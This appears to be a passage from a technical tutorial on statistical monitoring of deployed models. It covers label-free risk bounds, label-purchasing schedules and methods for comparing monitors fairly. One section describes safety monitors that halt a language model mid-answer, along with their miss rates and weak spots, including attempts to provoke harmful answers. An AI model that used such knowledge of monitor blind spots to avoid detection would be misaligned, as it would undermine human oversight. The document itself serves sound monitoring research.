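Schirmer and colleagues extended this approach to models that update themselves during deployment, and replaced the error estimator with the model's *uncertainty*. This is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.1. The probabilities don't need to be accurate, as long as wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones.

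Suppose the monitor calls a case uncertain if its uncertainty is above some cut-off, and confident otherwise. The error rate is then

P(uncertain) − P(uncertain and right) + P(confident and wrong).

The monitor can observe only the first of these three terms without labels. It replaces the second with its value in the source data, F₀, and drops the third. If U_t is the average probability of an uncertain case over all steps so far, the lower bound on the running risk is

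R̄_t ≥ U_t − F₀.

This is valid if, on average over the steps so far,

P(uncertain and right) ≤ F₀ + P(confident and wrong).

The last term makes this assumption weaker than Amoukou and colleagues' assumption, because confident errors can offset an increase in uncertain but correct cases. The monitor then subtracts margins for random error and raises the alarm if the result exceeds the usual rejection threshold.

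For a loss that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, the monitor also needs a cut-off τ above which a loss counts as high. The average loss is at least τ times the share of high losses, so the monitor has to multiply its bound by τ. With τ = 0.3, the bound could never exceed 30%, however badly the model did. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test for an increase in the share of high losses, which avoids multiplying by τ but is harder to interpret.

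Some self-updating models become more confident over time whether or not they become more accurate. So after each update, the monitor runs the new model on the same labelled source cases, usually 1,000, and sets a new cut-off for uncertainty.

### Severe noise, old portraits and a collapsed model

Schirmer and colleagues tested this monitor on photographs, school portraits and satellite images, with a tolerance of 5 points and a false-alarm limit of 20%. They plotted averages over 20 runs, which show whether and when the bound crossed the threshold, but not what share of harmful shifts the monitor would detect.

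When the photographs had severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every updating method tested, which took fewer than 800 images at 32 per step. It also detected the harm when a model trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969 classified later ones. It raised no alarm on clean photographs, or on the satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed below the threshold.

When the noise increased gradually, the bound stayed close to the one calculated from true labels. This is the best possible result if the assumption holds, because the label-free alarm then can't come before the supervised one. The plug-in approach missed the harm in three of the four gradual tests, and it raised a false alarm on clean photographs for one updating method.

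Schirmer and colleagues also tried the bound of Amoukou and colleagues, which raised a false alarm on clean photographs and missed the severe noise in three out of five cases. This wasn't a fair test of the original method, because Amoukou and colleagues designed it for fixed models, and the test replaced the trained error estimator with uncertainty.

A self-updating model can also fail because of its own updates. Schirmer and colleagues caused one to update so quickly that it put every image in the same class. The model's uncertainty might well have become useless at that point, but the monitor still detected the rise in errors soon afterwards. The monitor failed for models that update only their final layer, because their uncertainty hardly varied between images. Measuring the distance between an image and the model's typical example of the nearest class worked better for these models.

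The assumption held at most steps in these experiments, but under severe noise it failed throughout for the model that did not update itself. The alarm was still correct, because the model had become worse, but an operator with a fixed model can't count on the guarantee. Checking the assumption requires labelled data from after the shift, which the operator doesn't have.

### Confident errors and needless doubt

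A small example shows how a monitor that relies on uncertainty can go wrong. With a source error rate of 10%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and no margins for random error, the alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds 15%. F₀ is 9%.

| Situation | Uncertain and wrong | Uncertain and right | Confident and wrong | True error rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 6% | 9% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
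| Harmful shift, model becomes uncertain | 20% | 10% | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Harmful shift, model stays confident | 6% | 9% | 19% | 25% | 6% |
| Benign shift, model becomes uncertain | 7% | 28% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

In the second row, the monitor correctly raises an alarm, and the assumption holds because 10% is less than 9% + 4%. The stricter assumption of Amoukou and colleagues would fail here by 1 percentage point.

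In the third row, the model has become wrong but stayed confident, as might happen if a new microbe caused sepsis in patients who looked healthy to the model. The assumption still holds. The error rate is at least 6%, so the bound is valid, but it is so far below the true error rate that the alarm never goes off.

The assumption fails in the last row, because 28% is more than 9% + 3%. For example, a new scanner might produce grainier images that make the model less confident in answers that are still right. The error rate hasn't changed, but the bound rises to 26% and causes a false alarm that no amount of extra unlabelled data would prevent.

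Replacing uncertainty with a trained error estimator doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. Cao's error estimator, for instance, badly underestimated the error rate in South Dakota. And no label-free monitor can detect a harmful shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

### Which cases to label

In this example, even 20 labels would probably be enough to tell which of the shifts in the second and fourth rows is harmful. The monitor measures a similar share of uncertain cases in both rows, 30% and 35%, but the predictions are wrong for two thirds of these cases in the second row and only a fifth in the fourth.

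The choice of which cases to label also matters. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) considers an operator who buys a single batch of labels for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and 80% of the errors fall among the 5% of cases with the lowest model confidence. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain one error on average. Sampling 500 cases from the low-confidence group and 500 from the rest, then weighting each group by its true size, would cut the variance of the estimated error rate by about half. Marsigli's method also samples some cases within each group more often than others. The estimate stays unbiased even if the guesses about where the errors lie are poor, although very bad guesses can cancel the reduction in variance.

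### The wait for the next label

Cao studies when to buy labels rather than which cases to label. The operator sets a labelling rate b, the average share of cases the monitor may label while conditions are the same as in testing. The rate doesn't limit labelling after a shift, so once there are signs of a shift, the monitor can label every case until it has enough evidence.

Cao's main result is about rules that use only the labels bought so far to decide when to buy more. Let r be the risk after the shift, and let the probability of a false alarm within the first m cases be at most m/A. For strict false-alarm limits and low labelling rates, the worst-case delay is then at least about

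ln A / KL(r, θ) + 1/b.

The first term is the evidence time, which remains even if the monitor labels every case. The second is the wait for the next label. For the shift from California to South Dakota, with A at one million, the evidence time is about 820 cases. A labelling rate of 1% adds 100 cases, and a rate of 0.2% adds 500.

The wait is unavoidable because, until the monitor buys a label after the shift, its label history is the same as if nothing had happened, so nothing in that history can prompt it to buy one sooner. If a monitor labels every hundredth case and the shift comes just after a label, the next 99 cases go unlabeled. Cao uses Lorden's delay, which assumes the worst time for the shift. If the shift came at a random time, the average wait on this schedule would be about half as long. After the first label following the shift, each further case provides at most KL(r, θ)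 of evidence on average, so the time needed to gather evidence adds to the wait for that label.

The proof covers every rule that uses only the label history, so a rule can't avoid the wait by adapting to earlier labels. The proof requires a limit on early false alarms, because a minimum average run length isn't enough on its own. The exact bound subtracts correction terms, one of which is about 470 cases in the South Dakota example. The formula therefore shows how the delay grows as labels become scarcer, but it isn't a reliable minimum for a particular monitor.

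### Letting the inputs trigger labelling

Inputs don't need labelling, so a monitor can track them during the gap between labels. Cao's *input trigger* divides the stream into blocks and compares the average input in each block with the source average. If the difference exceeds a cut-off, the monitor labels every case in the next block. Cao sets the cut-off so that source data trigger labelling in a share b of the blocks. A CUSUM-type e-detector raises the alarm, using only the labelled cases.

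If a harmful shift also moves the inputs, the trigger starts labelling within a block or two, however low the usual labelling rate is. Cao proves that the worst-case delay is then close to the evidence time. The remaining wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so the trigger shortens the wait by about 1/b cases. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that the shift moves their average by a fixed amount. A small or gradual shift could take longer to trigger labelling.

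If the inputs keep the same distribution and are independent from case to case, they contain no information about when the shift happened. Cao proves that the wait of about 1/b then applies to every rule, including those that use inputs. The input trigger does much worse than this limit because it keeps labelling only a share b of the blocks.

Cao's *hybrid rule* handles both kinds of shift by splitting the labelling budget, usually equally, between the input trigger and a label-history rule. The label-history rule labels cases in short bursts and keeps a score that rises with each error and falls with each right answer. When the score drops below zero, the rule stops labelling for a fixed number of cases and then starts a new burst. After a harmful shift the score tends to rise, so one of the bursts eventually continues until the alarm. The hybrid labels a case if either part selects it,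 and uses every label as evidence for the alarm.

### Delays in simulated and census data

Cao first simulated a shift that changed the inputs and raised the risk from 7% to 14%, with a threshold of 10%. When the labelling rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, the input trigger's average delay stayed between 1,300 and 1,400 cases. The average delay of the fastest of 12 label-history rules rose from about 4,700 cases to 20,600.

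The census data showed a similar pattern. In this table, the income model moves from California to South Dakota. Cao stopped each run 200,000 cases after the shift and counted a run with no alarm as a delay of 200,000 cases.

| Labelling rate before the shift | Input trigger | Best of three label-history rules | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,160 cases | 3,970 cases | 82,900 cases |
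| 0.5% | 1,230 | 7,010 | 155,600 (30% of runs had no alarm) |
| 0.2% | 1,290 | 16,260 | 196,000 (92% had no alarm) |

With every case labelled, the monitor took about 880 cases to raise an alarm, and the input trigger took only 280 to 410 cases longer. Random labelling is slow because its labelling rate never rises. At a rate of 1%, the monitor takes about 100 times as long to gather the same evidence as it would with every case labelled.

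Across all the harmful shifts in the income data and in a second census task on travel times, the best label-history rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger. At a labelling rate of 0.2%, Cao's theorem predicts a wait of 500 cases, but the gap in the table is about 15,000. Most of that gap comes from how these particular rules work. To keep to a 1% labelling rate, a rule has to pause for about 400 cases after a burst, which lasts four labels on average, and several bursts may end by chance before one continues. Nobody knows whether a better rule could get close to the theoretical limit.

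The choice of shifts also favored the input trigger, because Cao selected harmful shifts that clearly changed the inputs. To test the opposite case, Cao used the reversed losses described earlier, which raise the income model's error rate to 27% without changing the inputs.

| Labelling rate before the shift | Label-history rule | Input trigger | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,900 cases | 136,000 cases (31% of runs had no alarm) | 9,600 cases |
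| 0.5% | 8,400 | 171,000 (63%) | 17,600 |
| 0.2% | 19,000 | 194,000 (92%) | 41,900 (1%) |

The hybrid took about twice as long as the label-history rule, as expected with half the budget, but it detected nearly every shift. When the inputs did change, its delay was within about 3% of the input trigger's. The hybrid therefore adds little delay in that case, and it protects against a shift that the input trigger would probably miss. In the travel-time task at a rate of 0.2%, the input trigger missed the reversed losses in all 500 runs, and the hybrid missed them in 49.

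Small increases in risk were harder to detect. When Cao increased the income model's error rate to 21.0%, less than one percentage point above the threshold, the original label-history rule raised no alarm within a million cases in 472 of 500 runs. Its score used rounded steps and tended to fall at any error rate below about 21.9%, so the bursts kept ending. A version with different rounding and no upper limit on the score always raised the alarm, after about 103,500 cases on average, but it was slower than the original for larger shifts.

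### The cost of a harmless shift

The input trigger can make labelling very expensive after a benign shift. When the income model moved to Washington DC, where it makes fewer errors than in California, Cao's input trigger requested labels for about 99.8% of cases, and those labels showed nothing wrong. In the travel-time task, both the trigger and the hybrid requested labels for almost every case from Alaska, another benign shift.

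At a labelling rate of 1%, an operator would expect to buy 2,000 labels for 200,000 cases, which would cost $10,000 at $5 each. After the move to DC, the bill would be almost $1 million. The operator would avoid a false alarm, but might well have preferred one to paying that much for labels.

Cao solves this by running another betting test in the opposite direction while the trigger is active. When this test gives enough evidence that the risk is below the threshold, the monitor treats the new inputs as normal and compares later blocks with them instead. In DC, this cut the share of cases labelled to about 2% overall, and to between 0.15% and 0.7% over the last 100,000 cases. It didn't delay any alarms for harmful shifts in the income data.

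This reset's error guarantee covers a model whose risk is too high throughout the test, but not one that starts well and then gets worse. In that case, evidence from the good period could lead the monitor to accept the new inputs just as the model begins to fail. Cao tried the reset only on the income task, where the risk stayed constant after each shift.

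## When does the average mislead, and how should two monitors be compared?

A researcher can calculate an average time to alarm only if every run produces an alarm. But tests end after a fixed number of steps, and some harmful shifts are still undetected by then. Leaving those runs out of the average favors monitors that miss many shifts.

Suppose a researcher tests two monitors on harmful streams of 200 steps each.

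| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with an alarm | 60% | 95% |
| Average time, leaving out misses | 40 steps | 70 steps |
| Average time, counting each miss as 200 steps | 104 steps | 76.5 steps |

A looks faster in the second row because its average leaves out 40% of the streams, probably the hardest ones. B may be just as fast on every stream that A catches. For example, B would still average 70 steps if it took 40 steps on those streams and about 121 on the 35% of streams that only B catches.

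The last row gives the *truncated average*, which counts a run without an alarm as lasting for the whole test. Engineers use nearly the same measure for short production runs. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) counts a run of I inspections without a signal as I + 1. Doing the same here would add less than half a step to either average.

A truncated average counts time only up to the end of the test, so it can hide large differences between monitors that often miss. One example is the previous section's comparison of the original and revised versions of Cao's label-history rule at an error rate of 21.0%. With a cut-off at 200,000 cases, the truncated averages were about 199,400 for the original and 101,900 for the revised version, so the revised version looked twice as fast. With a cut-off at a million cases, the same runs gave averages of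 about 977,000 and 103,500, which made it look more than nine times as fast. In 496 of the original's 500 runs, there was no alarm by 200,000 cases, so its average at that cut-off mostly reflected the length of the test.

### Stopping a language model in mid-answer

How misses are treated matters in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), which studies monitors that can stop a language model before it finishes a bad answer. Each answer is a separate stream. After every step, a second model, the *verifier*, scores how likely the answer is to be correct or safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed cut-off.

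Schirmer and colleagues choose the cut-off using finished answers that already have labels. A higher cut-off stops more bad answers but also more good ones. Their simpler method takes the highest cut-off for which

(good answers stopped + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of good answers in the calibration set and ε is the false-alarm limit. With 99 good answers and a limit of 10%, the cut-off may stop at most 9 of them. This keeps the false-alarm probability within 10% on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter method requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm probability to be within the limit. At 90% confidence, even an exact binomial bound would allow only 5 of the 99.

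These guarantees differ from the lifetime guarantee of supervised risk monitoring. They apply to each answer separately, so a monitor with a 10% limit may stop one good answer in ten for as long as it runs. They also assume that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a distribution shift can invalidate them.

Schirmer and colleagues compared their cut-offs with e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed for AI agents in *E-valuator*. At each step, a classifier uses all the verifier's scores so far to estimate the probability g that the final answer will be correct. If π is the share of correct answers in the calibration data, the evidence against the answer is

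M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

If 90% of answers are correct and g has fallen to 50%, M is 9, so the scores are about nine times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one. One version of e-valuator raises an alarm when M reaches 1/ε. By Ville's inequality, this would limit the false alarm rate to ε if M were exact, but M is an estimate. The other version sets the alarm level from the highest M that each correct calibration answer reached.

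The experiments used three measures.

- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good answers that the monitor stops.
- The *power* is the share of bad answers that it stops.
- The *detection delay* is the average fraction of an answer's steps that the model has written when the alarm comes. It covers only bad answers that the monitor stops.

In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. Schirmer and colleagues report that the sequential tests caught more wrong answers than the simple cut-offs but raised their alarms much later, while the cut-offs raised theirs about halfway through. The sequential test based on Ville's inequality had the highest power at strict false-alarm limits, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers. The other sequential test caught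 only about as many wrong answers as the stricter cut-off.

### What the delays can and cannot establish

An average delay that leaves out misses can make a useless monitor look excellent. For example, a monitor that stopped a random 10% of all answers at the first step would meet a 10% false-alarm limit and have the shortest possible delay.

Counting each miss as a complete answer solves this problem. The average share of a bad answer that the monitor prevents is then

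power × (1 − delay).

For answers of ten steps, the random monitor prevents 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. A cut-off that catches 70% of bad answers halfway through prevents 35%. A sequential test that catches 85% of bad answers after 65% of the steps prevents only about 30%. If its alarms came after 55% of the steps, it would prevent 38%. Catching more bad answers can therefore make up for later alarms, if they are not too much later.

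Some of the results from Schirmer and colleagues don't depend on this trade-off. On FineHarm, a dataset of harmful responses to single requests, the simple cut-offs had both the highest power and the shortest delays. In the mathematics test with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong answers, so misses can explain only a limited part of any difference in delay.

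The results under the stricter limits in the mathematics test are more doubtful, because a monitor with lower power may be catching mainly the obvious mistakes. In conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, the second version of e-valuator caught the most, but the cut-offs raised alarms sooner. A researcher would have to compare delays on bad answers that both monitors caught to decide which one detects them sooner.

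Even that comparison wouldn't measure the delay between the first error and the alarm, because the label for a mathematics answer records whether the final result is right, but not where the reasoning went wrong. An alarm halfway through the answer could come many steps after the first error, or before it.

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite about speed. Across six datasets and three agents, e-valuator stopped failing runs earlier than cut-offs on the verifier's score did, and it had higher power. The different tasks and verifiers may explain the disagreement. The team also measured the total text the agent generated, including in runs the monitor failed to stop. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while generating 80% as much text.

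Giving the monitors the same miss rate also makes their delays more comparable. Schirmer and colleagues show how to do this by calibrating cut-offs on bad answers instead of good ones. The number of false alarms then varies, and it was high when they allowed few misses. Two monitors with equal miss rates may still miss different answers, so their delays are still not fully comparable.

### A long run length can hide constant false alarms

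Monitors also need comparable false-alarm control, which matching their average run lengths doesn't guarantee. Cao proves this with a deliberately bad monitor.

1. Before the first case, the monitor makes a random choice. With probability 99%, it raises an alarm at the first case without buying any labels.
2. Otherwise, it labels every case and raises an alarm when a Shiryaev–Roberts score reaches 1,000,000.

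If there is no harmful shift, the runs that reach the second step last at least a million cases on average. The overall average run length is therefore at least

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,

or about 10,000 cases. The monitor also keeps to an average labelling rate of 1%, because only one run in a hundred buys labels. For the income model's move from California to South Dakota, its worst-case delay is at most about 840 cases. All three figures look good, but the monitor raises a false alarm immediately in 99% of runs.

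The stronger guarantee described earlier, which also limits early false alarms, rules this out. For an average run length of 10,000 cases, at most 0.01% of runs can have a false alarm at the first case.

Ordinary detectors have a milder form of the same problem, because the time to a false alarm often follows an exponential distribution. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) gives an example for patients who have had a heart attack. If the average run length is 180 measurements, the probability of a false alarm within the first 60 is 1 − e^(−60/180), or 28%.

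The detector raised an alarm within 60 measurements for 39% of the patients who survived, more than a calculation that assumes unchanging data would suggest. The paper attributes the excess to real but smaller changes in these patients' potassium levels. A monitor in use can therefore raise more unwanted alarms than such a calculation suggests.

### Matching false alarms in practice

Researchers often match monitors by simulating streams without a harmful shift and adjusting each alarm level until the average run lengths agree, but the match may not hold on new streams. Cao tried to give two label-buying monitors an average run length of 200,000 cases. One was triggered by inputs and the other by its label history. After calibrating them on 400 streams, Cao tested them on 500 new ones. The input-triggered monitor averaged about 192,000 cases and the other about 154,000, so Cao did not compare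 their delays at matched run lengths.

If the run lengths were roughly exponential, the average over 400 streams would have a standard error of about 5%. A 23% shortfall is hard to explain by chance alone, so an independent check is worthwhile even after a large calibration.

The mismatch probably matters less for the delay than for the false-alarm rate. By the usual logarithmic rule, the difference between 154,000 and 192,000 corresponds to about 0.22 units of evidence, or 13 fully labelled cases in the South Dakota example. In the main experiments, the two monitors' delays differed by thousands of cases, but those experiments matched the monitors' theoretical limits on false alarms, not their measured run lengths.

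A monitor's actual behavior can be very far from its theoretical limit. In Cao's failed match, the alarm levels guaranteed average run lengths of only about 27 and 23 cases, because the guarantee has to cover a model whose risk is exactly at the threshold. The actual model was safer than that, and the monitors rarely obtained labels. Two monitors with the same guarantee can have very different false-alarm rates, and the one with fewer false alarms will tend to be slower to detect harm. It is therefore useful to report both the guarantee and the measured false-alarm rate.

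Zhang and colleagues show a good way to report the measured false alarm rate. They simulated streams without a harmful shift and plotted the share of runs with an alarm by each step. In their question-answering test, this share stayed below the 15% limit throughout. Such a plot would reveal Cao's bad monitor at the first case.

### When a few long runs dominate

Even if every run has an alarm, monitors with the same average delay can have very different spreads of delays. Suppose two monitors both take 100 days on average to detect a shift. One always takes between 80 and 120 days. The other has exponentially distributed delays, so half its alarms come within 69 days, but one in ten takes more than 230 days and one in a hundred more than 460. If extra errors accumulate at a constant rate, the average harm is the same with either monitor, but an operator who couldn't survive a year of undetected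 errors would still prefer the first.

Quantiles show this difference. The 90th percentile is the time by which 90% of runs have an alarm, and it is about 230 days for the second monitor. Quantiles also show when a test is too short. If a monitor catches only 60% of streams before the test ends, we can compute its median time to alarm but not its 90th percentile.

Long runs can distort averages of false-alarm times too. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) studies charts that track the variability of a production process. It recommends setting the alarm limits to give a chosen probability of a false alarm within a chosen period, such as 25% within 1,000 samples. If the normal variability is known, the average run length, meaning the average number of samples before a false alarm, is then about 3,450. If engineers have to estimate the variability from earlier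 data, the same 25% criterion can give an average of about 6,800, because the chart needs wider limits and has more very long runs.

Cao's tests of random labelling show the opposite distortion, in which the average is too low because the test stops before the longest runs raise an alarm. For the move to Montana at a labelling rate of 1%, 38% of runs had no alarm by the end. The median delay was about 179,000 cases but the truncated average was 162,000. An average below the median is unusual for waiting times and suggests that the test ended too early.

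### The choice of shift can decide the winner

The two versions of Cao's label-buying rule also show that the ranking can depend on the size of the shift. The inputs stayed the same, the risk threshold was 20.1%, and Cao stopped each run a million cases after the change.

| Error rate after the shift | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 21.0% | 977,000 cases (472 of 500 runs missed) | 103,500 cases |
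| 21.5% | 585,100 (107 missed) | 61,800 |
| 23.0% | 41,400 | 28,500 |
| 25.0% | 14,500 | 16,500 |
| 27.0% | 8,400 | 13,100 |

A comparison at a single error rate depends on which rate is tested: the original is faster at 27%, but the revised version is more than nine times as fast at 21%. Averaging over the five rows would also favor the revised version, but mainly because the first two rows contain by far the largest numbers.

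Weighting each shift by how often the operator expects it and how much harm it does makes more sense. If a shift raises the model's error rate from 17.1% to 21%, the revised rule allows about 33,700 fewer errors than the original over the million cases. If the rate rises to 27%, the revised rule allows about 460 more. On these two scenarios alone, the original is better only if the larger shift is more than about 70 times as common as the smaller one.

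The timing of the shift can also change which monitor is faster. In the earlier example, where the error rate rose from 10% to 25% after 10,000 good cases, starting a new copy of the test at every case was far faster than running a single test. But if the shift is present from the start, the single test needs about 89 cases and the restarted one about 104, with the same 5% lifetime limit on false alarms. Someone who compared the monitors only on shifts that start at the first case would therefore choose the wrong one for a model that usually works well for months.

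Which detector is fastest also depends on how widely a change spreads. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams and compared six detectors, each with an average run length of about 1,000 steps. The change had the same overall strength whether it affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams. Detectors designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one was affected, but they lost their advantage as the change spread, and a detector designed for small changes in many streams became more competitive. An operator who monitors a model in 100 hospitals could face the same choice between detecting a broken scanner in one hospital and detecting a slight deterioration in all of them.

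Test streams should also have realistic dependence between cases. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed language model's interactions are statistically dependent, since users react to earlier answers and the model's information sources and tools can change. A simulation that draws individual questions at random removes this dependence. Drawing whole conversations instead would preserve at least the dependence within each conversation.

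### The monitors need the same threshold

A monitor with a higher threshold usually takes longer to raise an alarm and raises fewer false alarms, even if its statistical method is just as good. The threshold also determines which runs count as misses, because a shift that is harmful with a tolerance of 5 percentage points may be benign with a tolerance of 10.

Differences in the rejection threshold are easier to overlook. Suppose two monitors both have a risk threshold of 15%. One treats the source risk as known, while the other estimates it from 1,000 cases, which raises its rejection threshold to 18.9%. If the error rate is 25% from the start and each monitor uses the best Hoeffding line with a 5% limit on the deployment data, the first needs about 150 labels and the second about 400. The gap comes entirely from how they treat uncertainty about the source risk. To compare the alarm rules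 themselves, both monitors need the same source data and the same bound.

The monitors also have to track the same kind of risk. Otherwise, after a late shift, classifying alarms by running risk will count a current-risk monitor's early alarms as false, while classifying them by current risk will make a running-risk monitor look slow.

### How certain is the difference?

A difference between two averages may be due to chance, especially if delays vary a lot from run to run. Testing both monitors on the same streams reduces this uncertainty because a difficult stream tends to delay both. If their delays have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference over n paired runs is

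√[(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n].

With 100 runs per monitor and standard deviations of 100 steps, the standard error of the difference in average time to alarm is about 14 steps if the monitors use separate streams. If they use the same streams and their alarm times have a correlation of 0.9, it is about 4.5 steps, so a 30-step difference would be much clearer.

The bands in Zhang and colleagues' figures extend one standard deviation either side of the average, so they show how much single runs vary, not how precisely the average is known. Two averages can be statistically distinguishable even if their bands overlap, because with 100 runs the standard error of each average is only a tenth of the standard deviation across runs.

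Cao used paired streams and resampled the pairs to calculate 95% intervals. In one South Dakota test, adding a label-history rule to the input trigger multiplied the average delay by 0.996, with an interval from 0.992 to 0.998. The difference is statistically clear for this test on its own, but it amounts to only about 5 cases out of 1,156. In 475 of the 500 pairs, both monitors raised the alarm at the same case.

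Estimating the probability of a rare outcome takes many runs. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 50 runs, its true false-alarm probability could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no false alarms in 500 runs, it could still be about 0.6%.

### A procedure for comparing two monitors

The following procedure puts these precautions in order.

1. **Fix the threshold.** Choose one loss, one kind of risk and one risk threshold for both monitors. If the threshold depends on a source sample, use the same sample and the same confidence bound.
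2. **Choose the scenarios before looking at the results.** Include small and large harmful shifts, early and late ones, and gradual as well as sudden ones. Add streams without a shift, benign shifts and a model whose risk is exactly at the threshold. State how common each scenario is likely to be.
3. **Choose the clock.** Count from the shift if the aim is to measure harm to users, or from the threshold crossing if the aim is to measure how fast the monitor gathers evidence. Use the same number of labels per step, or report the labelling cost separately.
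4. **Match the false-alarm criterion.** Decide whether to limit the lifetime probability, the probability within a stated period or the average run length. Tune each monitor on one set of streams and check it on another. Report how many runs have a false alarm by several dates, because an average run length alone doesn't show early alarms.
5. **Run both monitors on the same streams.** Stop all runs at the same point and, if many have no alarm by then, repeat the test with a longer limit. Report alarms that come before the shift separately, so that they can't shorten the measured delay.
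6. **Report the misses with the delays.** For each scenario, give the share of runs without an alarm, the truncated average and its cut-off, the median and the 90th percentile. Write "not reached" if too few runs have an alarm to determine a quantile.
7. **Give the uncertainty of the difference.** Calculate an interval from the paired runs, and convert the difference into extra errors or costs to judge whether it matters. If the ranking changes between scenarios, report each result and the weights under which each monitor would be the better choice.
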